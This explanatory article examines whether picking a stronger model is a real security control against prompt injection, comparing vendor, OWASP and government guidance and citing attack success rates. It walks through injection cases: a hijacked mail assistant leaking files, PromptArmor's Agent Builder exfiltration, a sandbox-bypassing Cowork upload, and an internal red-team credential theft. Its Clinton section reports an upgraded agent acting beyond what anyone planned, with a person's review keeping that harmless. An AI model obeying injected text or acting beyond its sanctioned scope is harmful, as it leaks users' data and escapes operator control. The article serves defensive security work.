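# Model choice as a security control in AI guidance and procurement

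## What does it mean to use model choice as a security control?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions such as sending mail or running code. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which developer's model to use, and which version. This decision, model choice, usually depends on cost, speed and the quality of the work. Some software makers, including the makers of the open-source agent OpenClaw, also give security advice about it. They tell deployers that a newer or stronger model reduces the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Whether following that advice amounts to a security control depends on how the attack works and on what else a deployer gets with a "stronger model".

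### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they act on. When it doesn't, attackers can insert their own commands. For years, they typed database commands into web forms and the databases ran them, an attack called SQL injection. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets the text as a command.

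In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nothing in that calculation marks some parts of the sequence as instructions and others as data.

Applications build that sequence by joining pieces together. Microsoft (2025) describes the usual case in an account of its own defences: a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the application adds the page's text to the request and passes both to the model. The page's author has then written part of the model's input, and the model may follow anything in it that reads like an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker only leaves text where an agent will read it and never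 touches the system. In direct prompt injection, someone types the hostile text to the model.

Developers can defend language models by training them to give the user's instructions priority over instructions found in documents, marking outside text so that the model can tell it apart, and running detectors over that text. David C describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor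 place for a language model.

AWS's *Prompt injection security*, a page for customers who use models through Amazon Bedrock, compares prompt injection to SQL injection and recommends parameterised queries and removing or escaping special characters. This is sound advice for the ordinary code around a model, but it does little against a malicious instruction in plain English, which has no special characters to remove.

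### A mail assistant and its hijacking

A company might give an employee an AI assistant that reads their incoming mail and can search the company's files and send messages. Each morning the employee asks it for a summary of the inbox. One night a stranger sends the employee a message containing an instruction meant for the assistant. If the attack works, the assistant searches the files, sends what it finds to the stranger, and returns a normal-looking summary.

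Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report of test results and known risks published with the models, describes almost exactly this: an agent asked to summarise an inbox ends up forwarding a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same malicious message to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim, and it threatens every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

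A hijacked assistant might leak files. Microsoft also describes an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages come from a real account, so they pass the usual checks for forged senders. If the assistant could also run code, the attacker's commands might run with all of the user's permissions. In milder cases, the assistant only writes a slanted summary, which Microsoft does not count as a vulnerability unless it affects security.

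Prompt injection works on real products. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack succeeded 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research based on the day's emails. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) said the company had not yet seen attackers use the technique in significant numbers.

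OpenAI analyses such cases using the terms "source" and "sink", which come from older security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the office assistant, the source is incoming mail and the sink is the ability to send mail. File search gives the assistant access to files worth stealing. Removing any of these three would prevent the theft of the files but make the assistant less useful. Choosing a different model changes how often the model follows the stranger's text, but leaves all three in place.

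### Lowering the odds and forbidding the action

Most of the definitions under *security control* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe a safeguard or countermeasure prescribed for a system to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. Some add that the safeguard must meet "a set of defined security requirements". Somebody can check whether a measure meets the requirement "The assistant must never send a company file to an outside address", but "The assistant should run on a good model" is hard to check against anything. For practical purposes, then, a security control is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of an attack and that somebody can check is working.

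Microsoft divides defences against injection into two kinds. Probabilistic defences reduce the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail, even when the system contains an unpredictable component such as a language model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same division based on where a defence is applied. Measures applied to the model influence what an agent tends to do, while restrictions on its environment strictly limit what it can reach.

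Model choice is a probabilistic defence, and such defences can be very effective. Anthropic reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. A 0.1% risk is close to safe for one employee who receives one hostile email, but an attacker who sends that email to a thousand assistants would hijack one on average.

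An enforced control limits what the model can do, regardless of the model's output. *Building secure AI agents*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, gives an example. If a tool fetches a customer's analytics using an identifier that the model fills in, a hijacked model can fill in another customer's. If the programmer fixes the identifier when creating the tool, the model can fetch analytics only for the right customer. Vercel advises developers to assume that the attacker controls everything the model reads, and to ask what the model could then do. For the mail assistant, an equivalent control would be a mail server that refuses to deliver the assistant's messages outside the company. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading a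 stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the stranger has.

An exercise at Anthropic shows why the difference matters. In February 2026, an internal tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that hid a theft of credentials among routine steps. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, the defences in and around the model had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking outgoing traffic and restricting the file system so that Claude couldn't reach the credentials.

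Enforced controls fail too, but in a different way. They can work as specified and still not prevent the harm. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The mail server in the example has a similar gap, since it stops the leak to the stranger but not phishing links sent to colleagues.

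Approval steps fall between the two kinds of control. Software can enforce the pause before a message goes out, but a person makes the decision, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the tool's requests. For some problems, no enforced control exists yet. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but it calls deterministic detection of injected text an open research problem.

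### Three purchases under one name

"Use a stronger model" sounds like one measure. A deployer who follows the advice buys up to three things.

General capability is one property that may make a model more secure. A more capable model is better at working out what its user wants, and OpenAI reports that models became less vulnerable to crude injected commands as they became smarter. Attackers responded with messages that resemble social engineering used on humans. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist such manipulation better than a human would, but adds that using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

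Another factor is training against attacks. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions and uses automated attackers to find new weaknesses. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that the company keeps retraining its agent models against its best automated attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. A small model can receive much more of this training than a large one.

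The last is the vendor's safeguards, meaning the filters and action checks that the model's maker runs around it. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take.

Readers can use the published figures to partly separate these parts of the bundle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports the company's attacks on four models as they browsed the web, with ten attempts at each of 129 test scenarios. The percentages below are the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

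| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Mythos 5 belonged to the top class of Anthropic's range and Sonnet 5 to a lower tier, yet attacks on the bare Mythos 5 succeeded about thirty times as often, so capability alone clearly did not ensure robustness in this setting. The differences nearly disappear in the right-hand column, where auto mode was on and attacks on the worst of the four models succeeded once in 1,290 attempts. Someone using Mythos 5 in Anthropic's product with auto mode on would therefore have had much better protection than someone using the bare model in their own browser agent, even though both had chosen the same model. However, the low rates in the right-hand column cannot be assumed to hold in other settings. When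 Anthropic tested agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, adding the probes alone only reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%.

Many deployers build their own agents and call the model through an API, a programming interface that returns the model's output and leaves the rest to the caller. They get the model's capability and training but may not get the safeguards built into the developer's own products. OpenAI describes the security protections in its products as "tailored on a per-product basis", and its examples are features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding tool. AWS makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection and offers filters that they have to attach themselves. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly describes defending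 against injection as ongoing work for developers, while deployers can draw on established controls in their own infrastructure, such as sandboxes.

A deployer who picks Claude Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection is sometimes relying on a different model, because the older Opus 4.8 answers instead when certain safety classifiers fire on a request. In one external injection test, this happened in roughly half of the coding runs and in under 10% of the runs that used other tools. Anthropic found no loss of robustness in that test, with attacks succeeding 0.06% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

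### Other reasons to choose a model

Organisations also restrict their choice of model based on who made it and where the data goes. These concerns are reasonable but have little to do with prompt injection. AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* that inputs and outputs never reach the model's provider and never train its base models. A mail assistant covered by that promise can still forward the company's files to a stranger, because the assistant itself can send email.

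Another aim is to prevent misuse by the user, which requires the model to refuse harmful requests. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but differ in the safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to vetted users. An organisation that picks Fable over Mythos gets more protection against misuse by its own staff, but the underlying model that processes a malicious email from a stranger is the same.

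Two models can score alike on one of the two aims and differently on the other, even in the same kind of work. As coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 refused malicious requests from users at nearly the same rate, 89.42% and 89.00%. Anthropic reports that injection attacks in coding environments, without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. A buyer who compared only the refusal rates would have missed this twelvefold difference and seen no reason to prefer the newer model.

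### What a control needs

Model choice counts as a security control against injection only if the deployer has evidence that it works, can verify that it is working in their own system, and knows how it can fail.

The rule that keeps the assistant's mail inside the company easily meets these requirements. An administrator can send a test message to an outside address, confirm that the server blocks it, and repeat the test after every change. The rule's wording also makes clear how it can fail, since it covers only outside recipients.

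Evidence, verification and the failure mode are all harder to deal with when the control is a model. The evidence consists mostly of attack success rates measured with other people's scenarios, tools and safeguards. To verify a rate, deployers would have to attack their own assistant many times, because a handful of failed attacks is too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model. When the control fails, the hijacked assistant acts within its permissions. Anthropic warns that once injected text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. David C is a little more hopeful about detection because attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a deployer who logs the assistant's failed actions may catch an attack earlier.

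## What do software makers and AI vendors tell deployers to do?

Deployers who cannot run hundreds of test attacks have to rely on the documentation's recommendations, which can give model choice one of four roles. As a sole defence, a good enough model would make other measures unnecessary. As a first layer, the model stops most attacks and leaves the rest to other measures. As an entry condition, only agents with strong models may do risky work, such as running code or reading strangers' mail. As a minor extra, model choice is one item on a longer list. OpenClaw, Notion, OpenAI, Anthropic and Vercel all stop short of calling the model a sole defence, but their advice otherwise differs widely, and OpenClaw's developers changed theirs during 2026.

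### OpenClaw's first layer

OpenClaw takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can run commands on a computer, read and write files, and send messages. Users choose its model, either one hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic or one they run themselves.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, as it stood in September 2026, discusses model choice first. The developers cite a public competition in which the share of successful attacks ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only attacks that the agent also hid from the user. They conclude that the models they recommend are a real mitigation, "not just a soft guardrail". But they caution that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time, and that smaller or older models remain much easier to steer. They therefore advise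 users to treat model choice as the "first and cheapest layer" and to keep hard enforcement for "anything whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day", where the blast radius is the damage a hijacked agent could do. Hard enforcement means rules about which tools the agent may use, approval before it runs commands, a sandbox, and lists of the people and channels it will answer.

The same page also tells users to run a top-tier model of the newest generation on every bot that has tools or can reach files or networks, and to keep older, weaker and smaller models away from tools and untrusted inboxes. A warning box in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* calls the risk of using such models for this work "often too high". The mail assistant from the previous section would need a top-tier model both because it has tools and because it reads strangers' mail.

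These two pieces of advice are slightly at odds. If enforced limits cap the damage, a weaker model should be tolerable, and the developers partly accept this by listing conditions under which people may use one. If the user has set no limits, security depends almost entirely on the model. Users can easily end up in this position because sandboxing in OpenClaw is opt-in. Unless the user turns it on or configures something else, commands run directly on the machine that hosts the agent. Someone who picks the recommended model and changes no other setting may have little besides the model to prevent a malicious web page from getting the agent to run harmful commands there.

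In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026), an OpenClaw user, describes inviting strangers to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions not to reveal credentials or run code in response to an email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secrets. Irarrázaval concluded that "Model choice matters" and suspected that a smaller model would have done worse, but did not report testing one.

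The conditions also helped the assistant. It had instructions not to reply to emails, although it could. A real attacker would send one email to an assistant that had no reason to expect an attack, but after about 500 emails this one wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval also noticed that a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made the assistant treat everything after them as suspicious, and switched to processing each email in a fresh context.

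### How OpenClaw's wording changed

A mirror of the project's code repository preserves the documentation of 21 February 2026. In that version, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the developers put "access control before intelligence". Users should decide who can talk to the bot, then where it may act, and come to the model last, on the assumption that attackers can manipulate it. The document also contains a six-item order for fixing the problems that OpenClaw's built-in security audit finds:

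1. open access to a bot that has tools
2. exposure to the public internet
3. remote control of the browser
4. file permissions
5. plugins
6. model choice

That sixth place is limited evidence of how much the developers valued model choice as a defence against prompt injection. The list covers every kind of misconfiguration, and an unprotected network port is an emergency whichever model the bot runs, while the September page deals only with prompt injection. The February document also told users to run the "latest generation, best-tier model" on any bot with tools and to avoid weaker tiers, naming Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku as examples. Model choice was therefore a requirement in February too, and by September the developers had added the claim that a good model is a substantial defence in itself.

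The February text recommended one product, Claude Opus 4.6, as "strong at recognizing prompt injections". The developers later replaced this with advice to use the strongest latest-generation model available. An undated commit (a recorded change to the project's files) titled *docs: strengthen prompt injection warning for weaker models* then changed "Avoid" to "Do not use" and added the warning box. It also replaced a warning that older models "can be less robust" with a statement that older and smaller models are "significantly less robust". The commit cites no evidence for the stronger wording. The competition figures appear in the September text.

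Those figures support a narrower rule than the one the developers give. They write that robustness tracked capability "within a model family", and the Claude results fit that pattern, at 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. But Haiku, the smallest of the three, did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On these numbers, a user who followed the tier rule and chose Google's larger model would have been worse off than one who ignored the rule and chose Haiku.

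In February, OpenClaw described system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, as "soft guidance only" and contrasted them with the hard enforcement of sandboxes and allowlists. By September, its developers no longer considered a good model merely soft, but they did not consider it hard enforcement either. It is still what the previous section called a probabilistic defence, though its numbers have improved.

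Some of the enforced limits changed over the same months. In February, if a user told OpenClaw to run commands in the sandbox while sandboxing was off, the commands ran on the host machine. By September, an explicit request of that kind failed instead, which is safer. The advice on group chats became less strict. The February text called open group access a last resort that users should barely use. The September text describes groups as "a supported deployment, not a last resort" and reserves extra caution for rooms that anyone can join. The developers do not attribute this relaxation to better models.

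OpenClaw did not enforce the entry condition, at least in February. Its audit warned about models that looked outdated and could rate a small model with risky tools as a critical finding, but the developers described the check on outdated models as "not a hard block".

### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI makes a milder recommendation for Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents with little or no code. *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI risks in vendors' products, lists five things OpenAI tells users to do. Users should keep a human in the loop, make workflow steps pass data in a fixed structure, use recent models, keep untrusted text out of the developer's instructions, and turn on Guardrails, a feature that checks text as it moves through the workflow. Using a recent model is a minor item on this list and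 a weaker requirement than OpenClaw's. A small model released last month counts as recent, but OpenClaw's developers would keep it away from tools.

To test how such a workflow fails, PromptArmor built a sales assistant from three agents. The first read enquiries from a web form, the second fetched customer records, and the third sent emails to prospects. A malicious enquiry caused the third agent to email customer records to the attacker. PromptArmor then added a Guardrails check in front of that agent. The check used the default small model and let the malicious text through.

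The agent that read the form recognised the attack and declined to act on it, but decided it could safely pass the text along as long as it did not carry out the request itself. The next agents therefore received the attack word for word. This is relevant to model choice because the system leaked the records even though the model that read the form had resisted the injection.

PromptArmor complains that AI companies now leave the problem to users who may not understand it. Salespeople build workflows like this one, and they tend to omit approval steps because they want the workflows to run without them. For these users, "use recent models" is probably the easiest recommendation to follow, since they only have to pick a model from a menu.

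Elsewhere in its developer documentation OpenAI leaves the model out of the list of defences. OpenAI's *Deep research* is a guide to models that compile long reports from the web and from private files. OpenAI writes there that its models have several layers of defence but that "no automated filter can catch every case", and it tells developers to add controls of their own:

- connecting only servers that they run or have audited
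- logging and reviewing what the model sends out
- checking the content of each request to a tool against a fixed pattern
- splitting the work into phases, so that the model researches the public web first and reads private data in a separate call without web access

The last of these removes the combination an attacker needs, much as taking away the mail assistant's ability to send email would. OpenAI lets developers choose between a larger and a "mini" research model but does not say whether they differ in resistance to injection.

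Developers who connect private data through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools, must turn off approval of individual calls in this mode, which conflicts with the guide's own advice. OpenAI says human review adds little because searching and fetching only read data. But it explains on the same page that a search request can itself carry private information to whoever runs the server.

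OpenAI's more general *Safety best practices* recommends attacking one's own application before launch, having people review outputs, and limiting how much text a user can type. The text limit addresses direct injection but does little against instructions hidden in a web page. The list includes checking that a model suits its purpose, but nothing about choosing a stronger model to resist injection.

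When OpenAI does advise on choosing a model, as in *A practical guide to building agents*, it discusses task difficulty, speed and cost. The guide says a smaller, faster model may handle simple retrieval or sorting of requests, while a decision such as approving a refund may benefit from a more capable one. This is sensible engineering, but retrieval is often the step at which an agent reads text written by strangers. A developer who follows the advice could use the cheapest model for a step where OpenClaw's developers forbid it.

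The two can be reconciled if the small model cannot act. OpenClaw suggests a "reader" agent without tools that summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. This helps only if the summary omits the attack, and PromptArmor's form-reading agent passed the attack on. The separation also depends on a setting that users may overlook, because OpenClaw lets every pair of agents exchange messages by default.

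In its March 2026 article on resisting prompt injection, its fullest statement on system design, OpenAI asks developers to build the controls that a human employee would have in the agent's position. For example, a support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a lying customer, so separate software caps the refunds and flags likely phishing. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in the same way. It says training makes the model refuse most attempts to extract secrets from a conversation. If the model complies, a mechanism called Safe Url detects that information is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

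The article also offers an explanation for PromptArmor's result with Guardrails. OpenAI writes that systems that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss fully developed attacks, because the task amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Given this article, the advice to use recent models looks like a way to reduce how often the protective software is needed. OpenAI also runs its own persistent agents, similar to OpenClaw. Its summary of how it secures them lists trusted control services, sandboxing, automatic review, agent identity and monitoring, but does not mention the model.

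### Anthropic's advice to customers

Anthropic's developer page *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* calls Claude "inherently resilient" and presents everything else as additional steps. It advises developers to deliver outside text only through the channel reserved for tool results, label where that text came from, limit the agent's access to secrets and tools, and test the agent with hostile documents. It does not list choosing a stronger Claude model as a step.

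Many of the steps still depend on the model's robustness. Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions that arrive in tool results, so putting a stranger's email in a tool result helps only as far as that training works. The page does not treat robustness as something the customer selects. Its readers have presumably chosen Claude already, and Anthropic does not mention the choice between Claude tiers.

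Anthropic suggests using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check each tool's output for injected instructions before it reaches the main model. OpenClaw's February text told users to keep Haiku away from untrusted inboxes, but that advice concerned a different job. A screening model only returns a verdict, so the worst it can do is return the wrong one. Such errors did occur in PromptArmor's test, though the screen there was an OpenAI model.

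Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, ranks the defences more openly in *Zero risk isn't the job*. Clinton agrees that models are getting "meaningfully better at resisting injection" as they grow more capable, but adds that attack success rates are not zero. Clinton's team reviews a proposed agent by asking what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether anyone would notice. The review does not ask which model the agent runs. Clinton suggests that the strongest control against injection is a list of approved internet destinations, enforced by software the agent cannot change, so that a hijacked agent has nowhere to send what it steals. The Claude Cowork upload described earlier got past such a list.

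Clinton also gives a reason to be careful with upgrades. In November 2025 Anthropic moved an internal agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent helped with security incidents by reading logs, opening a chat channel and drafting the report. During one incident the upgraded agent found the cause before any human had arrived and, on its own initiative, asked another agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that limits on access should not depend on what people believe a model cannot do. OpenClaw's developers present a newer model as a plain gain in security, but in Clinton's example the newer model also did something nobody had planned for, and the existing limits kept it harmless.

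Anthropic takes a middle position in its account of its own products. It writes that protection in the model "can't stand alone" because it will never be fully effective, but that the model has to "pick up the slack" where limits on the environment are unavailable. That is the case in many small deployments, including an OpenClaw installation with the sandbox off. Anthropic does not recommend leaving out the other layers.

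### Guides that assume the model will fail

Some software makers give advice that doesn't depend on how well the model resists attack. Vercel, which tells deployers to assume that the attacker controls the whole prompt, calls containment "the only reliable defense". If the worst thing a hijacked model could do is unacceptable, Vercel recommends removing the capability that allows it. Its guide also treats the model's output as untrusted. An agent without network access can still leak data if the user's browser automatically loads an image whose address the model has written, and Vercel reports that GitLab Duo leaked data this way. The remedy is to clean the output before displaying it, which works equally well for any model.

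Nylas, which sells developers a way to connect software to mailboxes, applies the same idea to email. Its *Prevent prompt injection in email agents* offers four defences meant to "hold even when the prompt is hostile". One is to mark off the text of each message and tell the model never to follow instructions inside it. Nylas concedes that this alone won't stop a determined attacker and calls the defences after it the "load-bearing ones".

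The argument for this approach is that it never has to be revised when an attacker finds a new way to fool the model. But it makes agents less useful. An agent built on the assumption of total compromise cannot handle a stranger's email and a confidential file in the same process, and some people want an assistant that does exactly this. OpenClaw's developers are addressing users who have already decided to take such risks, which may explain why they rely more on the model.

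### What users of cheaper models get

Notion, which makes workspace software, shows the speed, intelligence and cost of each model in its model menu and warns that smaller models "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection". *How Notion 3.0 protects against prompt injection risks* suggests that users "consider selecting a larger model" when they work with sensitive data or content from untrusted sources. Choosing a larger model is optional, and Notion ranks careful handling of untrusted content among the most effective steps, whichever model a person uses.

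Notion explains the warning by saying that larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), tend to be better at telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones. This may be true in general, but there are large exceptions. For example, the lower-tier Sonnet 5 did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's browsing tests.

Only OpenClaw and Notion single out smaller models as a security problem. OpenClaw also has separate rules for people who use them anyway.

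| Source | Advice for someone on a smaller model | What the author offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Sandbox every session, allow only read-only tools and minimal file access, turn off web access unless inputs are tightly controlled | An open-source agent |
| Notion | Heed the warning; the same access limits and confirmations as for any model | Workspace software with a choice of models |
| OpenAI | Smaller models suit simple tasks; no separate security rules | Models and agent tools |
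| Anthropic | The same steps for every model | Models and agent products |
| Vercel | The same limits for every model | Web hosting and developer tools |

OpenClaw's rules for small models turn off web access and allow only read-only tools, so the agent can no longer do most of what people install it for. The developers consider small models "usually fine" only for a chat-only personal assistant with trusted input and no tools. Vercel's limits, by contrast, place the same burden on developers whichever model they can afford.

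OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when customers move to a more expensive model, yet in their developer guides they put less weight on model choice than OpenClaw's developers do. One possible reason is that a company with both cheap and expensive models has little to gain from telling customers that the cheap ones are easier to hijack. OpenClaw's developers have no such range of models, though in February they recommended a single company's product by name.

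Buying the best tier takes the least effort, since changing the model takes one setting while building a sandbox takes time and some skill, but whether it is also "cheapest" in money depends on volume. Irarrázaval paid more than $500 in model fees for the 6,000 or so emails of the public test, or roughly eight cents each. That would be a minor expense for a household inbox, but a company that receives 10,000 emails a day would pay about $800 a day at the same rate for as long as the agent runs. Such a company could adopt the default that Clinton recommends for personal email agents that also take in web search results, in which the agent may write drafts but a person reviews every message before it leaves the company.

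## What do standards bodies and government agencies say?

Most standards and official guidance treat resistance to prompt injection as the responsibility of the people who train a model, and tell deployers to plan for that resistance to fail. The documents rarely discuss choosing one model over another, and none in the table below sets a figure that a model has to reach.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free lists of common security risks. The lists have no legal force, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline.

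Prompt injection came first in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language model applications. The 2025 entry, *OWASP LLM01*, gives seven measures:

- instructing the model about its role and limits
- defining the format of its output and checking it with code
- filtering what goes in and comes out
- restricting its privileges
- requiring human approval for risky actions
- separating and labelling outside content
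- testing the system with simulated attacks

Choosing a more robust model is not among them. The advice on testing even tells testers to treat the model as an untrusted user.

OWASP took a harder line in the August 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project leads as writing "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and says they told readers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that prevention stays on the list at a lower priority. Neither Citadelo's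 checklist nor Respan's account of the ten entries includes choosing a stronger model.

OWASP's advice is about where to put effort. It doesn't address how to choose between two models of equal price, but a deployer should obviously take the one that attackers fool less often.

The 2026 ranking was also the first to use incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. These incidents made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because few attackers tried, or because people filed the incidents under the data theft that followed.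 If defences did keep the count down, better-trained models may have helped, but their contribution can't be separated from that of filters and permissions using the count alone.

The vote and the incident data matched more closely on "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third. Citadelo's example is a tool that summarises email but can also send it. OWASP recommends removing functions the job doesn't need, running the tool with the requesting user's permissions, and having a person confirm high-impact actions. The employer in the running example wants the mail assistant to send messages, so it can use only the last two remedies.

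OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 and refers readers to it when a model has tools, keeps memory between sessions and triggers consequences elsewhere. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The article reports operational constraints, strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight as measures, all of which a deployer can apply to any model.

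Mend.io, which sells security checks for code and AI components, goes further than OWASP in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. It accepts that models are improving quickly but argues that no component can limit the damage it does, and that a model's vendor shouldn't check the model's output. Mend.io has a commercial interest in the second claim, but the first holds regardless.

### Government guidance

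The UK National Cyber Security Centre's position comes from the post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model. He is particularly sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. The post does not give advice on which model to use.

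David C's rule for estimating the damage, which is close to Vercel's, is that designers should assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. That estimate is the same for every model. Security teams should therefore treat injection as a residual risk that no product removes. David C warns readers to beware any defensive framework, product or service that claims it can "'stop' prompt injection", and the warning would apply equally to a model sold as immune.

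NIST addresses the subject in three documents. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes training methods that developers can use to make models less likely to obey injected instructions, such as teaching them to rank sources by trust. Because none of these methods gives full protection, NIST suggests that application designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input and design for it, for example by using several models with different permissions. The taxonomy does not tell deployers to select a model for its robustness.

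NIST's control overlays for AI systems adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems, to particular uses of AI. An August 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes outcomes and lets organisations decide how to achieve them, so it is poorly suited to ranking models.

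In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand) discuss whether to use an agent at all, a question that comes before model choice. For repetitive tasks, they advise organisations to consider a full range of solutions, including cutting or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than an agent. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, summarises the rest of the approach as building in security controls from the start and deploying gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks. A company following this advice might start the mail assistant on internal newsletters, where a hijacking is less likely and less harmful, whichever model the company bought.

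### Who answers for the model

Other frameworks do cover the model's own resistance, usually as a duty of its developer. One mitigation in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, is to align a generative model with security policies during training or fine-tuning. A company that rents a finished model through an API can't do this, so it can only buy from a developer that has. ATLAS also lists measures the company can take itself, such as restricting an agent's permissions and having people approve its actions.

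TS 104 223, the baseline AI security standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, comes closest to treating model choice as a control. David C's recommendations follow this standard. It requires an organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the decision in writing, for instance by showing that no other supplier existed, and to put mitigating controls in place. It also calls for organisations to re-run evaluations on released models before using them, and for developers to treat a major update as a new model that needs fresh security tests. But the standard does not define "secured" by any rate of successful attacks, so an auditor could more easily check that a justification exists than judge whether it is any good.

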